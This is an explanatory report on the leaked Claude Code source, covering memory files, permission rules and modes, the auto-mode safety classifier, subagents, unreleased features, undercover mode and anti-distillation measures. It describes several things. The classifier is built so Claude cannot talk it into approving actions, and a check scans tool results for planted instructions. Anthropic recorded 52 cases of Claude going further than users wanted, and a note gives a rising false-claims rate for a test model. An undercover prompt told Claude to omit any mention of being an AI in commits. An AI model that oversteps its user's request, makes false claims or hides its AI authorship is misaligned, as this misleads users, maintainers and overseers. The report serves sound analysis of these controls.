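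Caching bugs can also cost users money. Around the time of the leak, AkitaOnRails relayed a report of two bugs that made Claude Code miss the cache, one in the standalone program and one in the option to resume an old session. According to the report, uncached tokens cost 10 to 20 times as much as cached ones, and the prices above support the lower part of that range. More than 500 users had complained that they were using up their quotas unusually fast. The bugs are a likely cause, but AkitaOnRails gives no evidence linking them to particular complaints.

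### Instruction files and memory files

Compaction applies within a single session. Claude Code carries information between sessions in ordinary text files, some written by the user and some by Claude.

Users write instructions for Claude Code in files called CLAUDE.md. There can be one for everyone on a machine, one for a single user, one shared by a project's team, and a private one for that project. A line might tell Claude to run the tests after every change. Liu and colleagues traced the code and found that Claude Code puts these instructions in a user message, not in the system prompt as AkitaOnRails says. They conclude that Claude will probably follow such instructions but may not. Moving them to the system prompt would not guarantee obedience either, because a model can disregard any text it reads. A developer who needs a guarantee has to use a permission rule, which the program itself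 enforces.

Claude's own notes have three levels, according to AkitaOnRails. The first is a file called MEMORY.md, which is always in the context and serves only as an index, with lines of about 150 characters. The second is a set of topic files that hold the information, which Claude Code loads when they seem relevant. The third is the transcripts of past sessions. Claude can search these for a particular word, but Claude Code never loads them whole.

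In the login project, for example, a line in the index might point to `auth-testing.md` for notes on the authentication tests, including that they need a simulated clock. When the developer asks Claude to fix `auth.test.ts`, Claude Code can load this one file and leave the notes on payments and page layout on disk. The index has to stay short because it takes up space in every call. An unreleased feature for tidying the memory would keep the index under about 25 KB (roughly 6,000 tokens, or 3% of a 200,000-token window).

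Claude saves facts about the user, the user's corrections, the state of ongoing work, and pointers to outside systems. It is not supposed to save what it could learn from the project itself, such as how the files are arranged. A saved copy would go out of date as soon as somebody moved a file.

An accurate note can become outdated, as `auth-testing.md` would if a colleague replaced the simulated clock. Claude Code therefore treats memory as a hint, and Claude is supposed to check a note against the project before relying on it. This is presumably an instruction that the program can't enforce, so it works only when Claude follows it.

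A model chooses topic files for Claude Code by scanning their headings and picking up to five. Many other systems search for similar passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Liu and colleagues point out that such a search can retrieve a single relevant entry, whereas Claude Code has to load a whole file. The advantage of Claude Code's approach is that users can open, correct or delete anything Claude has saved.

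### The claim that 1.6% of the code makes the decisions

The study's best-known number is that only 1.6% of Claude Code's source is "decision logic" and the other 98.4% is the code around it. Liu and colleagues did not measure this. They first attribute it to "community analysis", without a citation, and later repeat it as "an estimated 1.6%". They rank this kind of evidence as the weakest in their own grading.

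Descriptions of the study soon dropped this caution. VILA-Lab's page for the study opens by stating, without qualification, that "Only 1.6%" of the code is AI decision logic. A blog post about the study, *Claude Code*, called this the paper's "sharpest number". gentic.news' *Claude Code Reverse-Engineered* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, reported it as a finding by researchers from University College London.

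The 1.6% would be about 8,200 of the 512,000 lines. The study does not list those lines or define "decision logic" precisely enough for someone else to count them. For instance, it is unclear whether the prompts that tell Claude how to work would count as decision logic.

Some of the remaining 98.4% of the code, which VILA-Lab calls "deterministic infrastructure", also relies on a model. Auto-compact uses a model to write a summary. A model also chooses which memory files to load, and in one permission mode it helps judge whether an action is safe. Counting the lines for these features as deterministic understates how much of the program's behaviour depends on a model.

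The figure does convey that the loop is a small part of the code. File sizes, which are not estimates, support this. The file with the main loop is 68 KB, while the one that starts the program and sets its options is 804 KB.

Claude's decisions come from its weights, which are not in the source, so the share of decision-making code would be small in almost any harness. This small share therefore cannot show that the harness matters more than the model. Liu and colleagues write that the ratio "is not accidental" and suggest that the harness will set products apart as models become more alike. That may be true, but a count of lines doesn't measure how much each line improves the result.

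Mini-SWE-agent is a research harness of about 100 lines. Barbaste and colleagues record that in spring 2026 its developers reported a score of at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while the figure for Claude Code was 72.7%. The scores come from different models and dates, so they can't be used to rank the harnesses, but they show that an agent can do well on this test with very little code around the model. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the code in the larger harnesses serves other purposes, such as safety, the user interface and letting users add features.

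## How the leaked program authorises actions and delegates work

Claude Code can run commands on a developer's computer that delete files or send data to the wrong place, so it checks every tool request from Claude before acting on it. Users and administrators can write rules that deny an action, allow it, or make the program ask first. Liu and colleagues found that deny rules override ask rules, and that ask rules override allow rules. By default, the program asks the user about any request that matches no rule.

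This order holds even if the allow rule is more specific. If a company denies all shell commands and a developer allows `npm test`, the test command stays blocked. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenCode instead follows the last matching rule, so a later exception can override an earlier ban. Claude Code's order makes exceptions harder to write, but administrators can be sure that no other rule will allow what they have denied.

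### Seven permission modes

The permission mode decides what happens to requests that no rule covers. The leaked source defines seven modes.

| Mode | Effect |
|---|---|
| `plan` | Claude writes a plan and waits for the user to approve it |
| `default` | The user approves most actions one by one |
| `acceptEdits` | Claude can edit files in the project folder, and copy or move them, without asking |
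| `auto` | A classifier (here, a model that judges whether an action is acceptable) reviews requests that simpler checks have not settled |
| `dontAsk` | The program never prompts, but deny rules still apply |
| `bypassPermissions` | The program skips most prompts but keeps certain safety checks |
| `bubble` | A subagent's permission requests appear in the main session's terminal |

Users could normally select five of these. Claude Code used `bubble` only internally, and `auto` was available only where Anthropic had turned on a feature flag. Anthropic had already announced `auto` in March, before the leak, and offered it to Team customers as a research preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in `auto` instead of `default` since August 14, unless the user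 or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

### Why prompts are not enough

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it. Shortly before the leak, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of prompts. It described approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless. Anthropic published better evidence in August, by which time the approval rate was 97%. It had paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent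 with fatigue. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful, and Anthropic was promoting its own product. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which it takes as a sign that they read plans more closely. This is weaker evidence, since a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command.

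Anthropic responded by limiting what the agent can do and letting it work freely within those limits, so that it needs to ask for approval less often. Liu and colleagues treat the 93% figure as a reason for the strict order of the rules as well. They may be right, but Anthropic's article connects approval fatigue only with auto mode and the sandbox.

### One command through the layers

Liu and colleagues count seven independent layers of protection, and a request has to pass every layer that applies to it. In the earlier example, where Claude tries to run `npm test` to reproduce a failing login test, the layers affect the command as follows.

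1. The tool filter removes tools that the user has denied outright before Claude sees the list. If the user has denied the shell tool, Claude has no tool with which to request `npm test`.
2. A hook can block the command, change it, or require a prompt. If a hook approves the command, a deny rule can still stop it.
3. The rules can deny the command, send it to the user or allow it.
4. If no rule matches, the permission mode decides. The developer sees a prompt in `default` mode, and also in `acceptEdits` mode, because running tests is not one of the file operations that mode covers.
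5. In `auto` mode, the classifier compares the command with what the user asked for. Running the tests is an obvious part of fixing one, so it should approve.
6. If the developer has turned on the sandbox, it limits which files the tests can reach and whether they can use the network.
7. Approvals that the developer gives for one session end with it. If the developer resumes the conversation the next day, Claude Code restores the messages but not those approvals, and may ask about `npm test` again.

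The permission checks decide whether a command runs, while the sandbox limits what an approved command can do. The seventh layer limits how long an approval lasts and doesn't check the command itself. Barbaste and colleagues describe the same system as three layers: hooks, the classifier and the user's dialog. The two studies disagree more about what counts as a layer than about how the code works.

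When a layer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If it is running without an interface, it stops instead, because there is nobody to ask.

### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, Claude Code allows file reads and searches without consulting the classifier, because they cannot change anything. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and requests to start a subagent go to the classifier, unless a narrow allow rule already covers them.

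The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through only the cases the first has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The full system stopped 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, though 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

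The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that Claude could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before Claude reads the results. The leaked source also shows that Anthropic's own employees have a separate version of the classifier's permission instructions, which Anthropic's article does not mention.

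Engineer's Codex recommends that other developers use a model instead of fixed lists of permitted commands to decide whether a command is safe. Claude Code uses both. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and a model can assess commands that no rule covers.

### How the program assembles its tools

Claude Code builds its list of tools by starting with the built-in ones and removing first those that the current configuration excludes, then those that the user has denied. A simplified mode keeps little more than the tools for running commands, reading files and editing them. Claude Code then adds tools from outside services that the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. If an outside tool has the same name as a built-in one, Claude Code keeps the built-in one.

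Liu and colleagues count up to 54 built-in tools, while Barbaste and colleagues count 43. Both teams studied the same source, so the difference almost certainly comes from how they counted. The 54 include 35 tools that the program offers only under certain feature flags or settings, or only to Anthropic employees. Barbaste and colleagues do not explain their figure, but it may roughly reflect the number of folders of tool code. Liu and colleagues found 42 such folders, some of which could hold more than one tool. Neither figure is the number of tools in an ordinary customer's session.

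Tool descriptions take up context. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that listing some tools only by name shortens the initial prompt by about 40%. Outside tools take up the most context of any extension, because each brings its own description. A skill takes up less, since only a short description stays in the context until Claude needs the rest.

A user can attach a hook to any of 27 events defined in the source, including the start of a session, a change to a file and the moment before compaction. Five of the events belong to the permission system. A hook can run a script, contact a web service, prompt a model or start an agent to verify something. A team could use a hook to reject any edit to its payments folder, which an instruction in CLAUDE.md could not guarantee. Hooks use no context unless they add text to the conversation.

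### Subagents and their summaries

Claude can hand part of a task to a subagent, which runs the same loop in its own context window. This saves space in the main conversation. Suppose Claude has to learn how the login code is organised before it can fix the test. Reading 30 files of 2,000 tokens each would add 60,000 tokens to the main conversation, but if a subagent reads them and sends back a 500-word summary, the increase is only roughly 1,000 tokens.

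Claude starts a subagent by calling a tool, so the request goes through the permission system like any other tool call. Claude Code saves the subagent's full transcript in a separate file, but only its final reply enters the main conversation. Most subagents start without the earlier conversation, so Claude has to include everything they need in its request. If it leaves out the fact that the tests use a simulated clock, for example, the subagent has to find that out.

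The leaked version has up to six built-in types of subagent. One, called Explore, searches and reads code but has no editing tools. Another runs tests and similar checks. Users can define their own types in a text file that sets the instructions, model, tools and permission mode. A subagent normally works on the same files as the main session, but it can get a temporary copy of the project to keep its edits from interfering with other work.

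Subagents save context, but they can use more tokens in total. Liu and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that teams of agents working in plan mode use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session.

A subagent in the foreground can show the user a permission prompt, but one in the background generally cannot. Claude Code therefore refuses a background request that would need a prompt, unless the subagent can pass the question to the main session. In auto mode, the classifier checks the task when Claude delegates it, because the subagent will treat Claude's request as though the user had written it. Before the result comes back, the classifier reviews what the subagent did and attaches a warning if it finds a problem.

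### Coordinator mode

The source also contains a coordinator mode, which an environment setting or a feature flag turns on. A lead agent divides a task among several workers and collects their reports. The work has four phases: research, synthesis, implementation and verification. For a large change to a login system, for example, several workers might study different parts of the code at once. The lead would combine their findings into a plan, then assign the edits and the tests.

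Anthropic wrote this method as a prompt that tells the lead agent how to divide the work and to make sense of the findings before it assigns the next phase. Engineers can change the method by rewriting the prompt, but the order of the phases depends on the model following it. Barbaste and colleagues write that Claude Code "enforces" the phases, which is too strong a word for an instruction to a model.

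The program does enforce the list of tools. Workers get only 16 tools, including ones to search, edit files and run commands. The list has no tool for starting another agent, so a worker cannot set up a team of its own.

### Eleven harnesses compared

Barbaste and colleagues compared these choices with those of other developers. They studied eleven harnesses with about four million lines of code in total. Four come from the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and the other seven are open-source projects. The researchers divided each harness into the same seven parts, including the loop, tools, memory and safety, and compared how each part was built. They had examined eight of the harnesses in April, so they could also see what had changed in three months.

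They had only the leaked March snapshot of Claude Code, but read most of the other ten programs in July releases. They call their reliance on the snapshot the study's weakest point for reproducibility, because readers can get the other programs' code from public repositories. They also used Claude Code to help analyse the source and draft the paper, and say they checked the findings against the code. The July edition corrects several mistakes in the April one, including the language of Codex CLI's permission rules. The broad comparisons are therefore more reliable than the finer details.

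Claude Code's main protection is reviewing actions before they happen. It also has an operating-system sandbox, but the user has to turn it on. Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent, relies more on isolation. The operating system confines the commands that Codex runs, using different mechanisms on Linux, macOS and Windows. Codex also keeps certain folders read-only, such as the one that holds a project's version history, even when it can write to the rest of the project.

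With `npm test`, Claude Code mainly checks whether Claude should run the tests, while Codex mainly limits what the tests can do once they start. A review can take the user's intentions into account, for example by distinguishing a deletion the user asked for from one Claude thought would be helpful. Isolation does not depend on anyone judging the command correctly, but it allows changes within the permitted area whether or not the user wanted them.

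The contrast was already less sharp by July, when Codex also had permission rules, hooks and a model that reviews requests. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the remaining difference is what each company relies on to guarantee safety.

Google's Gemini CLI, like Codex, supports isolation on all three operating systems. Hermes, an open-source harness of about 642,000 lines, has no operating-system isolation of its own but can run commands in a separate container or on another machine. The developers of Pi, a deliberately small harness, left out a built-in sandbox because they thought users might mistake partial protection for a secure boundary. In April, the two largest harnesses in the study were also the two with isolation on every major system, and the researchers thought size might explain it. They dropped that explanation after adding Hermes and OpenCode, which are about as large but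 have no such isolation.

Without measurements of the harnesses in use, the comparison cannot show which design prevents more harm.

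## Unreleased features and models found in the code

The source map contained features that Anthropic had kept out of the public program, so many readers searched it for clues about future products. Some of the supposedly hidden features were already on sale when the code leaked. The feature that drew the most attention had still not appeared under its own name months later.

### Two kinds of feature flag

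Anthropic sets some flags when it builds a release. An engineer puts the code for a feature inside a condition such as `if (feature('KAIROS'))`, and the bundler replaces `feature('KAIROS')` with `true` or `false`. If the value is false, the bundler deletes the code inside, so customers can't turn the feature on. Anthropic can build another copy for its employees with the value set to true.

Anthropic controls other flags remotely. Every customer receives the code, and the program checks with a server whether to run it. According to *Claude Code's Hidden Features*, a guide based on the leaked source, Claude Code used a service called GrowthBook for this. Anthropic could turn a feature on for a few users, extend it to more, or switch it off in an emergency without publishing a new version. Anthropic's release notes confirm parts of this. An August entry describes a bug that made the program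 evaluate flags without knowing the user's subscription tier, which implies that a flag's value can depend on the plan. In November, the company added a setting that stops the program from fetching flags and leaves each one at its built-in default.

*The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, a chapter of an online guide to the source code, lists 89 build-time flags, while AkitaOnRails and Engineer's Codex count 44. The lower count may exclude flags unrelated to new features, such as two that only record which version of a basic Linux library the program is built for.

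### What a flag does and does not prove

A build-time flag proves that somebody at Anthropic wrote some code and wanted to be able to leave it out, but not that the company planned to release the feature. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* warns that a flag may belong to a prototype, an experiment or an abandoned idea, and 42 of the 89 flags appear only once or twice in the source.

A feature behind a flag may already have been released. Anthropic's release notes show that it opened remote control to customers on February 24, 2026, and that voice input covered 20 languages by March 5. Yet *Inside Claude Code* listed a voice interface among the hidden features, and AkitaOnRails listed flags for voice and remote control as signs that the roadmap was ahead of the public version.

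Comments in the code can also mislead. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* quotes one stating that the speech-to-text code could be reached only in employee builds. The comment was probably true when written, and nobody updated it after the launch.

### KAIROS, the background assistant

Claude Code normally does nothing until the user types a request. In KAIROS mode, the program would have periodically sent Claude a short prompt called a tick. Claude would then have decided whether to act or wait by calling a tool named Sleep.

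KAIROS had a tool for subscribing to pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review). If a developer had submitted a fix for the login test as a pull request and gone to lunch, KAIROS could have learned of a reviewer's comment. At the next tick, Claude could have read the comment, changed the code and run the tests. Two other tools that ordinary sessions lacked would have let it send the developer a file or a phone notification. It would have recorded its work in a daily log that it could add to but not rewrite.

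*The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* found that KAIROS also checked whether the developer had the terminal window in focus, and applied settings for autonomous work if not. The chapter calls this an increase in permissions, but the code it prints does not include those settings, so the claim is hard to judge.

Accounts differ on the 15-second limit. AkitaOnRails writes that KAIROS would defer any action that would hold up the user for longer than that. According to *Claude Code's Hidden Features*, the program would let a command start and move it to the background after 15 seconds. The second account is more plausible, since the program can't predict how long a test run will take. Since July, Claude Code has used the same approach for calls to outside tools, moving them to the background after two minutes.

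Some descriptions of KAIROS went beyond what the code shows. Engineer's Codex wrote that a user could close a laptop on Friday and find on Monday that KAIROS had been working the whole time. The session would have persisted, but a program cannot run on a sleeping laptop. oldeucryptoboi's *The Claude Code Leak* described KAIROS drafting a fix for "Line 42" and asking for permission to apply it. This illustrates what the tools might allow, but the source code does not show that the feature worked this well.

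### autoDream and the memory files

A feature called autoDream would start a subagent in the background to clean up Claude's memory files. The notes saved in these files can repeat each other or go out of date.

The program first checked the conditions that took the least computation. At least 24 hours had to have passed since the last clean-up, and the user had to have held at least five sessions in that time. The program also checked that no other copy of Claude Code was already tidying the same files.

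The subagent then worked in four phases:

1. In the orient phase, it listed the memory folder and read the index.
2. In the gather phase, it looked for new information in logs and old transcripts, and for notes that had become outdated.
3. In the consolidate phase, it merged duplicates, deleted facts that later evidence contradicted, and replaced relative dates. "The login tests broke yesterday" might become "The login tests broke on March 30, 2026".
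4. In the prune phase, it removed dead entries from the index and kept it under 200 lines.

The subagent could run only commands that read files, so it could not change the project while organizing its notes. VentureBeat wrote that autoDream turned "vague insights into absolute facts", but more detailed accounts mention only that it converted dates. VentureBeat's phrase is probably a garbled description of that.

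VentureBeat and *Inside Claude Code* describe autoDream as part of KAIROS. *Claude Code's Hidden Features* distinguishes the two and reports that KAIROS had its own version of autoDream for nightly use. A remote flag controlled the ordinary version, and users could override the flag in their settings. The autoDream code was therefore probably already in the public program, and some customers may have been using it when the source leaked.

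### ULTRAPLAN and remote planning

ULTRAPLAN ran plan mode in a copy of Claude Code on Anthropic's servers. The user would start it by typing a command or including the word "ultraplan" in a request. The local program would then check every three seconds, for up to 30 minutes, whether the plan was ready. The user would review the plan in a browser and could send it back for changes. After approving it, they could have Claude carry it out in the cloud or "teleport" it back to their own terminal.

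Anthropic released Ultraplan almost unchanged. Anthropic's weekly digest, *What's new* (2026), announced an early preview for April 6–10, one week after the leak. Anthropic (2026) wrote in that week's notes that users could comment on individual sections of a plan. The Decoder reported that the preview required a GitHub repository and did not work through other companies' cloud services. According to The Decoder, Shihipar said Ultraplan used about as many tokens as ordinary plan mode.

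The release notes for August 4 read "Removed ultraplan feature". In a notice to users, Anthropic explained only that it may change or remove research previews based on feedback, and recommended plan mode or ordinary cloud sessions. Either can do much of what Ultraplan did, which may be why Anthropic removed it.

### The Buddy companion

Buddy was a small animated creature that sat beside the input box and commented on the user's work. It came in 18 species, including a duck, an axolotl and a capybara, and five levels of rarity. About 60% of users would get a common creature and 1% a legendary one. Each creature had scores for qualities such as patience and snark.

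The program calculated the species, rarity and scores from the user's account ID, so the same person would get the same creature on every computer. It repeated the calculation each time it started, so nobody could get a legendary creature by editing a file. Claude wrote the name and personality once, and the program saved them.

The leaked source code set a teaser period of April 1–7 for `/buddy`. Anthropic announced the feature in its release notes on April 1, saying users could "hatch a small creature that watches you code". AkitaOnRails found a full launch planned for May, while *Claude Code's Hidden Features* describes the feature as permanent from April.

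Neither seems to have happened. *Claude Code Hidden Features* (2026), a fan site, records that Anthropic removed Buddy in version 2.1.97 on April 9 and that more than 511 developers signed a petition. Given its interest in Buddy, the site was likely to notice the removal, but it is weak evidence for the exact date. Anthropic's release notes for that week do not mention Buddy.

### Voice and remote control

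With voice input, the user held down the space bar and spoke, and a service on claude.ai turned the speech into text. The feature therefore required a Claude account, so customers with only an API key could not use it. Anthropic also had a remote switch to turn it off quickly if something went wrong.

Remote control connects a session on the user's computer to the claude.ai website. A developer can start a long task at a desk and follow it from a phone. The tools still run on the computer, and when Claude needs permission for a command, the request appears on the phone. Both features had launched before the leak, so the source code revealed only how they worked.

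### Codenames and the false-claims rate

The source used animal names for unreleased or internal projects. Tengu, a creature from Japanese folklore, was the name for Claude Code, whose remote flag names begin with "tengu". VentureBeat matched Fennec to Claude Opus 4.6, which customers were already using, and described Capybara as a variant of Claude 4.6 and Numbat as a model still in testing. It did not quote the code that supports these matches. Anthropic's release notes do not use the codenames, so they do not identify which released model, if any, was Capybara or Numbat.

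In the leaked code, an instruction to Claude about details to keep out of public code gave "opus-4-7" and "sonnet-4-8" as examples of unreleased models. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, but the next Sonnet model in its release notes was Sonnet 5, on June 30. Sonnet 4.8 was not necessarily a cancelled product, since the engineer who wrote the instruction may have picked the numbers only as plausible examples. The public learned of Mythos from the earlier draft announcement, not from the source code.

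The most quoted finding about a model was a note on how often Capybara made false claims. According to VentureBeat, the note listed a rate of 29–30% for version 8 in an unspecified Anthropic test, up from 16.7% for version 4.

The published accounts of the note do not identify that test, the number of cases or the definition of a false claim. If testers gave the model only impossible tasks and counted how often it reported success, a rate of 30% would be a serious fault, but it would not mean that 30% of its everyday answers were false. *Inside Claude Code* nevertheless states that the model made false or exaggerated claims around 30% of the time, and suggests that Anthropic had tuned it to jump to conclusions. The two figures support neither statement. VentureBeat called the numbers a benchmark for competitors, but a competitor can't compare its own model without running the same test.

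The note shows that Anthropic was measuring this fault and that a later version of a model could be worse than an earlier one. Whether customers ever used version 8 is unknown.

### What had shipped by December 2026

The table compares the leaked code with Anthropic's announcements. "Not announced" means a feature does not appear in the release notes for April to mid-August or for early November. Anthropic could still have turned on a remote flag without announcing it.

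| In the leaked code | Later release | Change or current status |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Not announced under this name | Several similar functions arrived separately |
| Push notifications, a KAIROS tool | April 15 | Works with remote control |
| Agents that start on a schedule or a GitHub event | Routines, week of April 13 | Run in the cloud |
| autoDream | Not announced | Possibly active for some users |
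| ULTRAPLAN | Ultraplan preview, week of April 6 | Removed on August 4 |
| Buddy | April 1 | Reportedly removed on April 9 |
| Voice input | Available before the leak | Also added to the VS Code extension |
| Remote control | February 24, before the leak | Still receiving updates in November |
| Summaries for returning users | Session recap, April 14 | Users can also request one |
| Background sessions | Agent view, May 11 | One screen lists all sessions |
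| Workflow scripts | Dynamic workflows, May 28 | Claude writes a script that directs many subagents |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | Opus 4.8 followed on May 28 |
| Sonnet 4.8 | Not announced | Sonnet 5 arrived on June 30 |
| Fennec | Opus 4.6, before the leak | VentureBeat's identification |
| Capybara and Numbat | Unclear | The release notes do not use these names |

The leaked code was a better guide to individual functions Anthropic later released than to whole products. A user can now have Claude watch a project, react to events on GitHub and send a notification, which covers much of what KAIROS was meant to do. On April 13, Anthropic made `/proactive` another name for `/loop`, a command that repeats a prompt. Since April, Claude has been able to choose the interval between repeats itself, which is the closest public equivalent of a tick. But the user still has to set up each loop or routine,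 whereas KAIROS would have looked for work without being asked. These releases may have reused KAIROS code or only its ideas.

Features and models close to release were the easiest to predict from the leaked code. Buddy, Ultraplan and Opus 4.7 all appeared within 16 days of the leak. Anthropic withdrew two of the three within months, which nothing in the code had indicated.

*The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* tried to estimate each feature's maturity by counting references to its flag, but rightly warned that a high count need not mean an early release. KAIROS had 154 references and a system for sharing memory within a team had 51, and Anthropic had announced neither. Session recap had two references and was released two weeks later. The flag for running cloud sessions on a customer's own machines appeared once, and Anthropic released that feature in August. The count mostly measures how many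 parts of the local program a feature touches, so it is a poor measure of maturity for features that run largely on a server.

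## Code that hid AI authorship, hindered copying and logged frustration

Some of the most criticised code was unrelated to future products. Readers found instructions to hide AI authorship, two measures against training rival models on Claude's output, a check that requests came from the official program, and a log of users' swearing. Only the log was clearly running for ordinary users. Three months later, developers found hidden markers in the published program that helped Anthropic spot users in China.

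### Undercover mode

Anthropic's employees use Claude Code on public projects as well as on the company's own code. Claude might therefore put the codename of an unreleased model in a commit message (the note describing a code change), according to *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* by finisky. Anthropic wrote undercover mode, a file of about 90 lines, to prevent that.

In this mode, Claude Code did not tell the model which model it was. Its instructions required Claude to leave out codenames, unreleased version numbers, and the names of internal projects and chat channels. They also banned the phrase "Claude Code", "any mention that you are an AI", and the co-author line that the program normally adds. Claude had to write commit messages "as a human developer would", describing only the change. For example, it could write "Fix race condition in file watcher initialization" but not "Generated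 with Claude Code".

The mode turned on automatically unless the program had confirmed that the project was on a list of internal repositories. Employees could force it on but not off. According to a comment in the code, this "guards against model codename leaks".

Ordinary users never had undercover mode, because the bundler removed it from public builds. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported on the mode without mentioning this, so readers could easily have concluded that Claude Code hid its contributions to all users' public work.

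By default, however, the public program labels commits and pull requests as generated with Claude Code and adds a co-author line naming the model to each commit, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*. Users can change or remove these labels. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7,786,771 public commits with the co-author line, by 185,517 people, over 13 months. Many users therefore left the labels on, though the count does not show how many turned them off. The developer Schmalbach found that Claude sometimes added the lines even when an older version of the setting was used to turn them off.

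Critics accused Anthropic of deception. alex000kim thought it reasonable to hide codenames but objected to having the AI "actively pretend to be human". In *banning all Anthropic employees*, the free-software developer joeyh wrote that Anthropic was making tools that "explicitly lie about the origin of patches". He said he would refuse contributions from all its employees and contractors. He urged any project to do the same if it requires a Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors certify their right to submit the code.

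On the discussion site Hacker News, user hombre_fatal replied that anyone could already turn attribution off and that the prompt was clearly about Anthropic's internal secrets. Another user, mzajc, objected that this reading ignored the ban on mentioning AI.

The need to protect codenames explains more of the prompt than critics acknowledged. The usual co-author line names the model, so it could have revealed an unreleased one. But the prompt also ruled out a line such as "written with AI assistance", which would have revealed nothing about the model. The prompt did not tell Claude to claim that a person wrote the code, so "lie" is too strong a word for the omission. The omission could still mislead a project that asks contributors to disclose their use of AI.

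Some projects ask contributors to disclose their use of AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of contribution guidelines, found that disclosure is mainly meant to help maintainers, the people who review contributions, check AI-generated code. The project picoclaw makes contributors choose one of three levels, from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing servers, asks anyone using an AI agent to mention it in the pull request's title. A pull request written entirely according to the undercover prompt would break both rules unless the employee added the disclosure by hand.

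Maintainers would struggle to recognise such work. *AgenTag* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies which coding agent wrote a pull request. Its F1 score for Claude Code (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was 0.717 with the agents' own labels and 0.446 without them. The gap is partly circular, because the dataset used Claude Code's label to identify its work. Still, the low score without labels suggests that Claude Code's style alone is not enough to identify it.

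### Fake tools and summarised text

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Claude Code sessions are good material for this because they show step by step how Claude uses tools to solve a problem. The leaked source contained two measures to make recorded sessions less useful to a rival.

The program could ask Anthropic's server to add fake tool definitions to the system prompt. A rival that trained a model on the recorded session might then teach it to call tools that do not exist. alex000kim does not explain how text added on the server would get into a recording of the traffic between the program and the server. Perhaps the fake tools affected Claude's replies, which the recording would include. A commenter on Hacker News objected that tool definitions take up tokens, so Anthropic would have to either charge customers for the fake ones or report token counts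 that did not match the bill.

The fake tools feature required a build-time flag and a remote flag, and worked only in the terminal program with a direct connection to Anthropic's API. The leaked source does not include the remote flag's value, so it is unclear whether any ordinary users had it.

The other measure could hide what Claude writes between tool calls. While fixing the login test, for instance, Claude might explain that the simulated clock starts at the wrong time and then ask to edit a file. The server could replace that explanation with a summary and a cryptographic signature, so a rival recording the session would get only the summary. On later calls, the server could use the signature to restore the original text for Claude to continue from.

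The user would presumably also have seen only the summary, which would have made it harder to follow what Claude was doing. But this measure applied only to Anthropic's employees.

alex000kim wrote that readers' views of these measures would depend on their views of distillation, which some critics compare with AI companies' own training on copyrighted books. He expected anyone serious about distillation to find workarounds after about an hour with the source, and thought the law offered Anthropic better protection.

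In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using around 25,000 fake accounts to conduct 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to ChinaTechNews' *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026). If the accusation is correct, Anthropic's defences had not prevented large-scale copying, though it is unclear how many of the exchanges went through Claude Code.

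### Client attestation

Claude Code used client attestation, a way for a server to check that a program is genuine. The information accompanying each request included a placeholder of five zeros. Just before the request left the computer, lower-level code outside the JavaScript replaced the zeros with a computed value that the server could check. alex000kim compared this to digital rights management, the technology that restricts the copying of films and music.

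A commenter on Hacker News asked whether the leak would let any program produce a valid attestation value. It did not directly, because the source map covered Anthropic's TypeScript but not the lower-level code that computed the value. Outsiders soon reverse-engineered the attestation anyway.

alex000kim called attestation the technical enforcement behind the OpenCode dispute, but the source is not enough to show that. A build-time flag controlled the feature, and he acknowledged that the server might only log a wrong value instead of rejecting the request. The npm version of Claude Code also ran on Node at the time, without the lower-level code, so attestation cannot have covered every genuine customer. According to another commenter on Hacker News, Anthropic was detecting other programs by the pattern of their requests.

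Some ordinary users of the standalone program may therefore have had attestation turned on, but they would not have noticed any difference. It was meant to identify the program, not the person using it. It threatened subscribers who wanted to use their plans in other software, and they objected more to Anthropic's restriction than to this way of enforcing it.

### The frustration log

Claude Code checked each prompt against a fixed list of words and phrases, including "wtf", "this sucks" and "so frustrating". It used a regular expression, a decades-old way of searching for patterns in text. If it found a match, it recorded the prompt as negative in Anthropic's usage statistics.

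This feature was active for ordinary users. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* reports that Boris Cherny confirmed the Claude Code team used it to judge "if people are having a good experience" and displayed the results on a dashboard. It also quotes the developer Rahat Chowdhury, who found that a match did not change how Claude Code behaved. Employees had a fuller mood classifier, which could trigger a request to share their transcript when they seemed upset.

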